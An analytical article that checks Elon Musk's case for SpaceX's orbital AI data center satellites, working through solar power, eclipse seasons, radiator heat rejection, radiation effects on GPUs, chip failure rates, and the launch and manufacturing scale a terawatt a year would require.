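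The array is still large for a satellite. Jeff Thornburg, a former SpaceX engineer, told Fortune (2026) that orbital data centers would need "ginormous" arrays that do not yet exist. In The Singju Post's transcript, Dahl says that AI1's radiators are about as big as the solar arrays on the V3 Starlink, SpaceX's next communication satellite. The radiators total 107 square meters, so AI1's array would be five to six times the size of the V3's. The International Space Station has carried about 2,500 square meters of panels for years, so Thornburg's objection applies more to building such arrays by the thousand than to their size.

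### Whether a panel does five times as much in space

Musk made the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and repeated it to Patel in February. In pv magazine's *Musk at WEF* (2026), he attributes about 30 percent more power to the lack of air, and the rest of the gain to having no night, seasons or weather. He told Patel that the atmosphere causes a 30 percent loss, which would mean 43 percent more power in space. The gain is 36 percent by the standard rating, so both versions are roughly right.

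Most of the advantage comes from more hours of sunlight. At Patel's capacity factor of 25 percent, a ground panel produces as much power as it would under constant sunlight of 250 watts per square meter. A dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km is in sunlight 96 percent of the time, according to *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (Cooper and Nikas, 2026). A panel there receives an average of about 1,310 watts per square meter, 5.2 times as much.

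That ratio slightly overstates orbit's advantage, because a capacity factor already includes losses from heat and wiring. The next table instead compares electricity output, using AI1's 250 watts per square meter, reduced by 4 percent for time in shadow, and a ground panel that produces 220 watts in full sun. The capacity factors for the desert and the cloudy site are typical round values.

| Ground site | Capacity factor | Average output per square meter | AI1's advantage |
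|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, with panels that turn to follow the Sun | 30 percent | 66 W | 3.6 times |
| Sunny, on Patel's assumption | 25 percent | 55 W | 4.4 times |
| Cloudy, such as Britain or northern Germany | 11 percent | 24 W | 9.9 times |

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google (2025) put the advantage over a panel at mid-latitude at up to eight times, which is within this range. Someone building a solar-powered data center would choose a sunny site, so four or five times is a fairer figure.

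Musk could have claimed a larger advantage for orbit by comparing the panels needed for continuous power. A steady terawatt on the ground takes 30,000 square kilometers of panels, including the extra ones for winter and cloudy weeks. A terawatt in orbit takes a little over 4,000 at AI1's output, so the ground needs about seven times as much panel area. A ground site that burns gas in bad weather needs fewer panels, which brings the ratio back toward five. These ratios compare only panel area, and one panel in orbit could still cost more than seven on the ground.

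### Shadow, radiation and drag

Sunlight is almost constant in a dawn-dusk orbit at the altitudes SpaceX has chosen, though Musk likes to say that it is "always sunny in space". The orbit follows only the Sun's average position, while the real Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south of the equator over the year. Near one of the solstices, sunlight reaches the orbit at enough of a slant that part of every lap falls in Earth's shadow. Cooper and Nikas calculated how long this eclipse season lasts, and their method reproduces the published seasons of three solar observatories to within a few days.

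| Altitude | Days a year with eclipses | Longest eclipse | Share of the year in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 97 | 21.7 minutes | 95.2 percent |
| 800 km | 74 | 16.9 minutes | 97.3 percent |
| 1,000 km | 56 | 13.0 minutes | 98.5 percent |
| 1,200 km | 36 | 8.7 minutes | 99.4 percent |
| 1,400 km | 0 | none | 100 percent |

In its technical filing, SpaceX asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km to maximize the time its satellites could generate solar power. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized the constellation only between 500 and 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Every satellite will therefore have an eclipse season. In its application, SpaceX had also promised sunlight "up to more than 99% of the time" in the higher orbits, but Cooper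 and Nikas find that this takes an altitude of about 1,110 km, which is above the authorized limit.

At 600 km, a satellite spends 379 hours a year in shadow, so shutting down the chips during each eclipse would reduce the year's computing by only 4 percent. The chips alone would need 41 kilowatt-hours to run through the longest eclipse. Supplying that would take about 520 kg of batteries, a quarter of AI1's weight, if the batteries hold 200 watt-hours per kilogram, discharge halfway and keep 80 percent of their capacity as they age (all within Turyshev's ranges). Pausing looks like the better choice for work that can wait. The operator could also divide the satellites between orbits that cross the equator northbound at dawn and orbits that do so at dusk. The dawn group has its eclipses around December and the dusk group around June, so eclipses would never affect the whole fleet at once.

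Outside the dawn-dusk orbit, satellites would need batteries, contrary to Musk's claim. SpaceX also applied for orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, which are cheaper to reach and closer to many users. At 500 km, a satellite in one of these is in shadow 36 percent of the time, for up to 36 minutes per orbit. To keep its chips on, it would need 72 kilowatt-hours of storage, which it would draw on about 28,000 times in five years. Batteries that discharge deeply that often wear out quickly, and batteries large enough to discharge by only 40 percent each time would weigh over a ton. By Turyshev's formula, the solar array would also need to be about 60 percent larger to recharge the batteries while running the chips.

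Musk told Patel that the orbit need not be polar, since a satellite leaves Earth's shadow "if you just go high enough". That takes more height than he implied. Even at 2,000 km, a satellite in a 30-degree orbit spends 23 percent of its time in Earth's shadow. Satellites in geostationary orbit spend less than 1 percent of the year in shadow, but they are almost 36,000 km up.

Radiation also increases with altitude, and it damages the crystal structure of solar cells and lowers their output. Bargatin and colleagues chose about 1,600 km to avoid eclipses altogether, and estimate a dose there of about 1,000 rad a year inside a housing with 20 mm of water and aluminum. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect 150 rad a year at 650 km behind 10 mm of aluminum. Solar cells have only a thin cover, so they receive far more radiation than the chips in either design. Partly for this reason, Bargatin and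 colleagues propose cadmium telluride cells, which withstand radiation well but convert only about 10 percent of sunlight to electricity. At that efficiency, AI1 would need around 1,100 square meters of them.

Drag, by contrast, favors higher orbits. At 600 km, the air still has a density of around a ten-trillionth of a kilogram per cubic meter when the Sun is moderately active. If AI1's array flew face-on through it, the drag would be about 4 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a small paper clip. Over a year, that would slow a two-ton satellite by some 60 meters per second, which an electric thruster can make up. Drag should be lower in a dawn-dusk orbit, because the Sun is off to the side and the array flies nearly edge-on for much of the year. But the air's density can rise more than tenfold when the Sun is active. Compared with 600 km, drag is several times stronger at 500 km and about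 a tenth as strong at 800 km.

### The Kardashev argument

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in a 1964 paper on how extraterrestrial civilizations might transmit information. In its license application, as quoted by the FCC (2026), SpaceX called its constellation the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the entire output of its star. In the June video, Musk treats the scale as one of the most objective measures of a civilization's progress.

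His figures are easy to check. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight 6,378 km in radius, which carries 174,000 TW at 1,361 watts per square meter.

| Quantity | Power | Compared with the sunlight Earth intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| One terawatt | 1 TW | 1/174,000 |
| World electricity use, 2025 average | 3.3 TW | 1/53,000 |
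| One petawatt | 1,000 TW | 1/174 |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 174,000 TW | 1 |
| One microsol, a millionth of the Sun's output | 386 million TW | 2,200 times |

Earth receives 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output, so Musk's "half-billionth" is right. He is also right that humanity uses much less than a trillionth of that output. A trillionth would be 386 TW, and the world uses about 20 TW, counting all fuels as well as electricity.

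In February, Musk told Patel that a millionth of the Sun's power would be about 100,000 times the electricity the world generates, "give or take an order of magnitude". The correct figure is nearly 120 million times, so he understated how far away his goal is by a factor of more than a thousand. In June he said only that the increase would be much more than a millionfold, which is true.

The argument holds for the microsol, which panels on Earth could not collect. At AI1's output per square meter, collecting it would take a square of panels 1.2 million kilometers on a side, about three times the distance to the Moon.

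The argument is not a reason to put the first terawatt in orbit, because a terawatt is less than a hundred-thousandth of the solar power Earth intercepts. Land would run short at around a petawatt, but world electricity use would have to grow 300-fold to reach that. At the growth rate the IEA expects for 2025 to 2027, about 3.6 percent a year, that would take about 160 years. AI could make growth much faster, but then the case for orbit would depend on a forecast of AI demand, not on the size of the Sun. Huot, the video's host, comes close to this point when he says there has to be a need for the power.

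Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google make better use of the same fact. They also start from the Sun's enormous output and conclude that the best way to power AI will probably be to tap it more directly "at some point in the future". They then work backward to what engineers would have to learn first, such as how to fly satellites in tight formation. If computing will eventually move to space, learning early how to do it has some value. That is a good reason to launch prototypes, but it isn't enough to decide whether to add 100 GW a year in 2029 or 50 years later.

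### Factories and a launcher on the Moon

Musk thinks launches from Earth can add about a terawatt of computing a year before rocket fuel becomes hard to supply. To add a petawatt a year, a thousand times as much, he would move most of the manufacturing to the Moon. At Davos he had spoken of "hundreds of terawatts a year". Lunar factories would make the solar cells and radiators from local material. The chips could come from Earth, or might eventually be made on the Moon too.

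A mass driver, an electric motor laid out as a straight track that pushes cargo with magnetic fields, would then send the satellites into deep space. It would work far better on the Moon than on Earth, because the Moon has no air and its gravity is a sixth as strong. A satellite needs to reach only about 2.4 km per second to escape the Moon, compared with 11.2 km per second for Earth. A track that accelerated satellites to that lunar escape speed at ten times Earth's gravity would be about 29 km long.

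Reaching the Moon's escape speed takes only 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, which a satellite with AI1's 70 watts per kilogram would generate in about 11 hours.

The difficulty is the amount of material. At 70 kW per ton, adding a petawatt of satellites a year would mean launching 14 billion tons, more than seven times the world's annual steel production. The launcher would have to launch 450 tons every second, which would draw about 1.3 TW even with no losses, or two-fifths of the world's current electricity use. If the satellites weighed a tenth as much for the same power, the total would still be 1.4 billion tons a year.

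Earth could supply the bare chips for lunar satellites, but the circuit boards, connectors and cooling plates would have to come from lunar factories. A terawatt a year of complete AI1 satellites weighs 14 million tons, which is Musk's ceiling for launches from Earth at this specific power. Spread over a petawatt of lunar satellites, the same mass would allow about 2 kg for each satellite the size of AI1, or 29 grams per GPU, which is enough only for the silicon.

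Such an industry would be far beyond anything that exists, but adding a petawatt a year, it would still take 386,000 years to reach a microsol, even if no satellite ever wore out. If each satellite lasted five years, capacity would level off at five petawatts, about one part in 77,000 of Musk's goal.

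## Whether the satellite is an easy engineering problem

Long before it builds any lunar factory, SpaceX has to build a two-ton satellite that runs for years without hands-on maintenance. Musk's third premise is that this is not especially hard, because an AI satellite has fewer complicated parts than a Starlink. He also says that "cooling is actually much easier in space". At a Terafab event in March 2026, he dismissed the "bizarre debate about radiators in space" and pointed to SpaceX's 10,000 satellites (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*).

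The argument is fair for solar arrays and lasers, which SpaceX has made in volume for years. Starlink's antennas, which AI1 does without, are harder to design than a radiator, but SpaceX has already solved that problem, so dropping them saves mass and money without removing much risk. The risk lies in the two new parts, a liquid cooling system for 150 kW and a rack of data center chips that nobody can repair. Neither needs an invention, but it is unclear how long they will keep working.

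The Starlink fleet is weaker evidence about heat than Musk suggests. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the solar array of a V2 Mini, a current Starlink model, produces about 28 kW. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) puts the coming V3 at about 60 kW. A communication satellite also transmits some of its power as radio signals, while an AI chip turns nearly all of its power into heat. AI1 has to collect up to 150 kW of heat from a single box of electronics.

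### How much heat a panel can shed

A surface in a vacuum loses heat according to the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Emissivity, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

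AI1's radiators are meant to shed 1,400 watts per square meter, or 700 from each face. By this equation, that requires a surface temperature of 342 kelvins, or 69 °C. At that temperature, the 110 square meters of radiator on SpaceX's slides would shed just enough heat to match the chips' peak power draw.

That calculation leaves out the heat the panel absorbs. Earth emits infrared radiation, and at 600 km it fills much of the view. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that this adds 34 watts per square meter to the shaded back of a Sun-facing panel at that height, and a simpler geometric estimate gives about 54. A radiator edge-on to both the Sun and Earth would absorb about as much on each face, so it would have to run at 73 to 76 °C to lose 700 watts net. If one face pointed straight down, it would need to be close to 80 °C. Heat from the solar arrays would increase the load further, with an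 array at 70 °C that filled 5 percent of the radiator's view adding another 30 watts per square meter.

AI1's radiators are usually compared with the International Space Station's. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported in Tom's Hardware, the Station's main cooling system rejects about 70 kW through 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million. The radiators therefore reject 166 watts per square meter, and Musk expects more than eight times as much per square meter from AI1. Much of the gap comes from different operating conditions. The Station's ammonia coolant leaves the radiators just above 0 °C because it has to keep a crew and their equipment cool. A surface at 70 °C emits about 2.4 times as much heat as one at 3 °C, and the heat it absorbs from its surroundings offsets a smaller share of what it emits. The Station's panels also have to work beside large, warm structures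 and in changing sunlight, while a dawn-dusk orbit lets AI1 keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun.

Turyshev assumes 2,500 square meters of radiator for a megawatt of computing, or 400 watts per square meter. One side of a radiator at about 24 °C would emit that much if it absorbed no radiation. At that rate, AI1 would need 375 square meters for its peak load, over three times the area in SpaceX's design. Musk's smaller panels are physically possible only because they would run hotter.

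Cooling is easier in orbit in one respect, which is that it takes less power. Musk allows 40 percent extra power for cooling on a hot afternoon in Memphis, mostly because the equipment there has to push heat into warm air. AI1 needs cooling power only for its pumps. A water-like coolant has to flow at about 3.6 liters per second to carry 150 kW with a 10 °C rise in temperature. Pumping it against a pressure drop of two atmospheres at 50 percent efficiency takes about 1.5 kW, or 1 percent of the satellite's power. Operating in orbit also avoids heat waves and local objections to water use.

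### From the chip to the panel

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chip must be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. In a liquid-cooled rack, heat passes from the transistors through the chip's package into a metal cold plate, and coolant in the plate's channels carries it away. On the ground, the coolant releases its heat to outside air or water. In AI1, the coolant instead flows through the radiator panels and returns to the chips.

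This chain limits how hot the radiators can be. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which SpaceX now plans to fly, work with coolant at 45 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the transistors then reach 85 to 90 °C, and that coolant can rise to about 60 °C before the chip reaches Nvidia's limit of 105 °C and has to slow down. The table lists their estimates alongside the heat AI1's radiators could shed, using their figure for the heat from Earth. It assumes that the panels' average temperature equals that of the coolant entering the chips. This is roughly right because coolant is a few degrees warmer than the panel around it but enters the chips at the coolest point of the loop, and these two differences roughly cancel.

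| Coolant entering the chips | Clock speed | Energy per token | Heat shed by 110 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 108 kW |
| 60 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 131 kW |
| 85 °C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 177 kW |

A token is the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes in one step. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated the last two rows from the published 45 °C figures, and they say experiments would have to confirm the extrapolated values.

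If they are about right, AI1's radiators are large enough for its average load but too small for its peak. To shed the average load of 120 kW, the panels must run at about 53 °C, which is cool enough for the chips to run without throttling, though more slowly and less efficiently than on the ground. To shed the peak load of 150 kW, the panels must reach about 72 °C, and the chips would have to throttle. Short bursts at peak load would be fine because the coolant can absorb the extra heat. A hundred kilograms of coolant, warming by 20 °C, would absorb an extra 30 kW for nearly five minutes.

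SpaceX could fix this with larger radiators. At 45 °C, the satellite would need about 153 square meters of radiator to shed 150 kW, roughly 40 percent more than the slides show. This would make the satellite heavier, but it is an ordinary design change.

Musk would rather make chips that tolerate more heat. He told Patel in February that raising the operating temperature by 20 percent, measured in kelvins, halves the size of the radiator. The arithmetic is correct, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, and 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. But 20 percent above 45 °C is 109 °C, which is hotter than Nvidia allows inside the chip, let alone in the coolant. Hotter chips also use more energy because their transistors leak more current. By Gaalema and colleagues' estimates, going from 45 to 60 °C raises the energy per token by 29 percent but the radiator's output by only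 22 percent. For a given number of tokens, hotter coolant would therefore require a larger solar array without shrinking the radiator. Musk's approach makes sense only for chips designed from the start to run hot, and SpaceX has chosen Nvidia's chips for now.

### Pumps, leaks and small impacts

Spacecraft designers distrust pumped loops because they have moving parts and liquid under pressure. In July 2010 a pump failed on the Space Station and shut down one of its two main cooling loops. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule docked at the Station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide. The Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid, a natural grain of rock or metal moving at many kilometers per second.

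SpaceX has planned for both pump failures and leaks. Tom's Hardware reports that the design includes redundant pumping loops and built-in shielding against micrometeoroids. The satellite can switch to a second pump within seconds, but leaks are harder to deal with because the radiators have to be large, thin and exposed.

Counting both faces, AI1's radiators have a surface area of 220 square meters. Standard models of the natural meteoroid flux imply that grains of 0.4 mm or more will hit a surface of that size around ten times in five years. If coolant tubes occupy 5 percent of the surface, the chance that at least one of those grains hits a tube is roughly 40 percent. Man-made debris would raise the risk, and shielding over the tubes would lower it.

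A puncture could disable the whole satellite, depending on the layout of its coolant loop, which SpaceX has not published. If valves can isolate a damaged section, AI1 could lose half its radiators and still shed about 65 kW at 60 °C. Without such valves, a single hole could drain the loop, and the chips would overheat unless the satellite shut them down in time.

Eclipses add a smaller complication. Pausing the chips during a 20-minute eclipse saves batteries, but the radiators keep losing heat. If each square meter of radiator holds 5 kg of aluminum and a little under a liter of water, the panels would fall from 55 °C to freezing in about ten minutes. Plain water would freeze and burst the tubes, so SpaceX would need to use a strong antifreeze mixture, use ammonia as the International Space Station does, or keep the chips warm by running a small amount of work.

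### What radiation does to the chips

Radiation harms electronics in two main ways. A single fast particle leaves a trail of electric charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1. This is called a bit flip, and it is one kind of single-event effect. It usually does no lasting harm, but it can corrupt a calculation or crash a computer. Radiation also does cumulative damage, because charge slowly builds up in a chip's insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the total radiation dose in rads, each equal to a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

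Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the first radiation test of a high-performance AI chip. They exposed one of Google's Trillium TPUs, running at full power with its host server, to a 67-million-electronvolt proton beam from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The beam delivered 2 to 1,000 rads a minute while the chip ran memory tests, pure computation and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers expect a shielded chip in orbit to receive 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

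| Effect | Dose in the test | At 150 rads a year |
|---|---|---|
| First irregularities in the memory | 2,000 rads in total | after about 13 years |
| Permanent failure from accumulated dose | none up to 15,000 rads | none within 100 years |
| Silent error in a calculation | one per 17 rads | one per chip every 6 weeks |
| Memory error beyond automatic repair | one per 44 rads | one per chip every 15 weeks |
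| Crash of the chip | one per 5,000 rads | one per chip every 33 years |
| Crash of the host server | one per 400 to 450 rads | one every 3 years or so |

Cumulative damage therefore looks like a minor problem. The memory can withstand almost three times the dose expected over five years. Shielding a half-cubic-meter box with 10 mm of aluminum would add only about 100 kg, or a twentieth of AI1's weight.

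Transient errors are mostly a nuisance. If each of AI1's 72 GPUs had the same error rates as a Trillium, the satellite would have one or two silent errors a day and an uncorrectable memory error every 36 hours. Its 36 host processors and their memory would add a crash every two weeks. If each crash or memory error stopped work for ten minutes, the satellite would lose about 45 hours a year, or half a percent of its time. Rubin GPUs contain more silicon than a Trillium, so the true rate could be a few times higher, which would still be tolerable.

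Silent errors do not stop the machine, and Musk told Patel that neural networks withstand bit flips well because a few wrong values among trillions of parameters make no difference. The test supports him for inference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate about one error per 3 million inferences, at one inference per second, and consider that probably acceptable. They say the effect on training needs further study.

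Operators who need more certainty can run every calculation on two chips and compare the results, a method called lockstep (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lockstep would halve each satellite's computing output, so SpaceX is unlikely to use it for ordinary AI work. Error-correcting memory, which Nvidia already builds into data center chips, reduces output much less.

Proton-beam tests leave out the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, such as iron, which deposit far more charge and can cause a latch-up, an accidental short circuit inside the chip that may burn it out unless something cuts the power. Researchers in Barcelona, working with the European Space Agency, exposed two of Nvidia's small Jetson modules to heavy ions at an accelerator in France. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* reports that one module, the Orin, corrected about 80 percent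 of the events and that the team saw no destructive latch-up. Those results are encouraging, but they may not apply to a Rubin GPU, which draws 1,800 watts compared with a Jetson's tens of watts and uses a different manufacturing process and type of memory.

One large Nvidia chip has flown in orbit, an H100 data center GPU from 2022 that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 on a 60 kg satellite called Starcloud-1. Starcloud later used it to run Google's small Gemma model and to train a tiny language model on Shakespeare's works. The flight showed that an ordinary data center GPU can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit, but it did little to test AI1's harder problems. An H100 gives off at most 700 watts of heat, less than a two-hundredth of AI1's peak. One chip is also a very small sample. Even if it ran for a year without a fault, the true chance of failure could still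 be as high as 95 percent a year, at the usual level of statistical confidence.

### Chips that nobody can replace

AI chips fail often on the ground, and technicians replace them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call replacing them simple and cheap on Earth but "obviously impracticable in space".

Some of the best figures on how often this happens come from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. That is an annual rate of 6.1 faults per hundred GPUs, or 9.1 with the memory faults. A restart clears some faults, and Meta's count doesn't separate these from permanent failures, so the table includes a milder case in which only a third of the faulty GPUs are permanently lost.

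| Assumption | Lost per year | Lost within five years | Out of 72 GPUs | Average capacity lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of GPU faults are permanent | 2.0 percent | 10 percent | 7 | 5 percent |
| All GPU faults are permanent | 6.1 percent | 26 percent | 19 | 14 percent |
| Memory faults are permanent too | 9.1 percent | 36 percent | 26 | 20 percent |

Between a tenth and a third of the GPUs would probably fail within five years. Most of those would work for part of the mission, so in the middle case the satellite still delivers 86 percent of the computing it would have delivered with no failures.

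Musk told Patel in February that SpaceX can reduce the repair problem by running the GPUs on the ground first and launching only those that survive, since many electronic parts that fail do so early. This is standard practice for electronics and would probably help. Meta's GPUs were fairly new at the time, so its figures may well include many early failures. But a rocket launch would shake the chips in AI1, and in orbit they would run hotter than on the ground and would heat and cool repeatedly as workloads changed and the satellite passed through eclipses. No published data show which effect is larger.

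The rack's design could matter more than the chips' failure rate. In Nvidia's rack, the 72 GPUs sit on 18 boards, four to a board. On the ground, a technician pulls out the whole board when one of its GPUs fails. If a dead GPU in orbit also disabled the other three on its board, the middle case would be far worse, since 70 percent of the boards would lose at least one GPU within five years. SpaceX needs hardware and software that can isolate a dead chip and keep the rest running. It also needs to contain failures in power supplies, switches and pumps, any of which can disable many GPUs at once.

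Agüera y Arcas and colleagues regard spare chips as the simplest remedy. In the middle case, SpaceX would have to launch 98 GPUs to have 72 still working at the end of a five-year mission. This would be expensive because the GPUs are likely to be among the costliest things aboard. Turyshev models another approach, in which the operator accepts losses and keeps reserve satellites in the fleet. It would be natural for SpaceX simply to let each satellite lose computing capacity as its GPUs fail.

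Losing GPUs over time would also ease the power problem. An aging solar array might supply as little as 112 kW, but if a quarter of the GPUs had failed by then, the rest would draw only about 88 kW on average. SpaceX could therefore leave out some of the extra panels that a repairable computer would need.

### Solar cell, chip and radiator in one panel

AI1 gathers electricity across its solar array, brings it to a box in the middle, and pumps the heat back out to separate radiators. To avoid moving electricity and heat that far, Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose building the satellite from thousands of flat panels, each with solar cells on the front, a small computer in the middle and a radiator on the back.

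A panel is 1.7 m square and supplies 1 kW to a computer module 20 cm long and 7 cm wide. The module sits in front of a vapor chamber, a sealed, flat space 2 mm deep that contains a little water. The chips' heat boils the water, the vapor spreads across the panel and condenses on the cooler parts, and a fine mesh wicks the liquid back without a pump. Because the heat spreads over a large area, the radiator can work at around 35 °C and the transistors at around 40 °C.

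The satellite can radiate as much heat as it needs to. Each square meter of its back has to shed about 467 watts: 363 from the computer, 80 that leak through from the hot solar cells, and 24 from Earth at the proposed altitude of 1,000 km. At 35 °C, with the assumed emissivity of 0.92, each square meter emits 470 watts.

Cooler chips are more efficient, and Gaalema and colleagues extrapolate that chips in these panels would run 27 percent faster than chips with coolant at 60 °C and use a quarter less energy per token. A micrometeoroid that pierced a vapor chamber would disable one kilowatt and leave the other panels running. The full design has 16,000 panels in a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long. It would supply 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tons, or more than 100 kW per ton, compared with 70 for AI1. The strip would fit in a single Starship.

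However, almost every part would be new. The solar cells would have to work at 70 °C because their waste heat can escape mainly from the front. The plan calls for perovskite on very thin silicon, a promising type of cell with little record of surviving for years in space. The chips, their packages and the vapor chambers would all be custom. The chambers would also have to survive the drop from sea-level pressure to vacuum within minutes during launch.

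Spreading out the chips also slows communication between them. Neighboring panels would exchange 800 gigabits per second over copper, far less than GPUs exchange inside Nvidia's rack. Gaalema and colleagues therefore designed the satellite only for inference. They calculate that 512 panels could serve 256 users of a large model at once, at 553 tokens per second each.

Others are also merging the parts. The startup Sophia Space is developing flat tiles that combine solar cells, computing and passive cooling. Gaalema and colleagues report that the company expects to build arrays of up to 2,500 tiles that last 30 years. The tethered design by Bargatin and colleagues also gives each computing node its own radiator. If orbital computing grows to the scale Musk wants, it is more likely to end up using designs like these than a ground server rack with solar panels attached. For 2027, SpaceX has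 sensibly chosen the version that uses chips already in production.

### The design in December 2026

On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer that SpaceX's Starmind satellites are to carry. The two companies designed it together, and it has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors as the ground-based Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. In a technical post that day, NVIDIA (2026) gave the computer's peak speed as 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion operations a second, in a four-bit number format suited to inference.

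Nvidia aims to reduce the rack to a third of its mass and volume. The result would weigh about half a metric ton, roughly a quarter of AI1's weight, according to Faisal's *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (2026). A circuit board called a midplane replaces the internal cables and connects 18 computing boards to nine boards of switches, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Fewer cables should mean fewer connections that could shake loose during launch. Faisal adds that the hardware can recover from bit flips and uses materials that give off little gas in a vacuum. Such gas can settle on lenses and other cold surfaces.

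The announcement answers several doubts about whether data center chips can be packaged for space, but it settles less about cooling. SiliconANGLE reported that when Nvidia presented an earlier space module in March 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the cooling was still a work in progress. Kyber Galaxy uses a liquid loop connected to deployable radiators, but Nvidia leaves the cooling, spacecraft, solar arrays and communications to its partners, which for Starmind means SpaceX. GeekRadar points out that Nvidia's design notes give only a peak speed and not the speed a satellite can sustain.

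Power will also be tight. Musk sized AI1 around the older GB300 rack. Gaalema and colleagues give 1,800 watts for a Rubin GPU, so 72 of these GPUs would draw 130 kW. That would leave 20 kW of AI1's 150 kW for the 36 processors, the switches, the pumps and the lasers. SpaceX may have to cap the GPUs below their rated power, as operators on the ground do when power is short.

No AI1 had flown by early December 2026. Griessel reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, discussed the plans at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10. According to Griessel, the company aims to launch the first of the satellites in 2027 and build them at Gigasat, a new factory in Bastrop, Texas. Nvidia is also aiming for 2027. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two Suncatcher prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, so it may be the first to fly TPUs in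 the orbit that both companies want to use.

Prototypes will show temperatures and sustained computing speed within days, but the chip failure rate will take a few months to estimate. Ten satellites would carry 720 GPUs, and at Meta's rate about 11 of them would fail in the first three months, enough for a rough estimate. Failures that disable a whole satellite are rarer, so their rate will take longer to measure. To be 95 percent sure that nine out of ten satellites would last five years, SpaceX would need about 140 satellite-years of operation without a single loss, which would take ten prototypes 14 years.

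A fleet would accumulate 140 satellite-years sooner. At the rate Musk hopes for by the end of 2027, one month's output of 700 satellites would do it in about eleven weeks, but by then SpaceX would have launched about 1,700 more of the same design. Even a large fleet cannot speed up wear, so if the pumps tended to fail in their third year, SpaceX would not find out until late 2029 at the earliest, when, by Musk's best guess, it would be launching 100 GW a year.

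## What a terawatt a year would require in rockets, solar cells and chips

Musk's fourth premise is that SpaceX can go from 1 GW a year at the end of 2027 to 100 GW a year two years later, and eventually to a terawatt a year. Today's rocket, solar and chip industries could support a gigawatt a year. At a terawatt a year, solar cells are the only one of the three products that today's factories could come close to supplying.

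| Needed each year | 1 GW | 100 GW | 1 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI1 satellites | 6,700 | 670,000 | 6.7 million |
| Mass at 100 kW per ton | 10,000 tons | 1 million tons | 10 million tons |
| Mass at 70 kW per ton | 14,300 tons | 1.4 million tons | 14.3 million tons |
| Starship flights at 100 tons each | 100 to 143 a year | 27 to 39 a day | 11 to 16 an hour |
| Solar array | 4 km² | 400 km² | 4,000 km² |
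| Full-size processor chips | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Installed capacity after five years | 5 GW | 500 GW | 5 TW |

The table uses each satellite's peak power of 150 kW. Using the average load of 120 kW would raise the number of satellites by a quarter. If SpaceX's 70 kW per ton also refers to peak power, the mass would rise by a quarter too, to about 17,900 tons per gigawatt.

### How much a kilowatt weighs

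*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Musk was using 100 kW per ton by October 2025. Eight months later, SpaceX showed a design with 70 kW per ton.

Even 70 kW per ton is ambitious. Nvidia plans to cut its rack to a third of its mass, or about half a ton, which implies that the ground version weighs about 1.5 tons. A GB300 rack draws around 140 kW, so if it weighs about the same, it draws 93 kW per ton before solar panels or radiators are included. SpaceX therefore could not have reached 100 kW per ton with an unmodified rack. At 70 kW per ton, a 150 kW satellite can weigh at most 2.14 tons, and the ground rack would take up 70 percent of that.

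The lighter computer makes the figure more believable. The next table adds up the main parts, using the best solar arrays in Turyshev's range and fairly light aluminum radiators.

| Part | Assumption | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Nvidia's target for Kyber Galaxy | 500 kg |
| Solar array | 150 kW at 165 watts per kilogram | 910 kg |
| Radiators and coolant | 110 m² at 5.9 kg per square meter | 650 kg |
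| Radiation shielding | 10 mm of aluminum around the computer | 100 kg |
| Total | | 2,160 kg |

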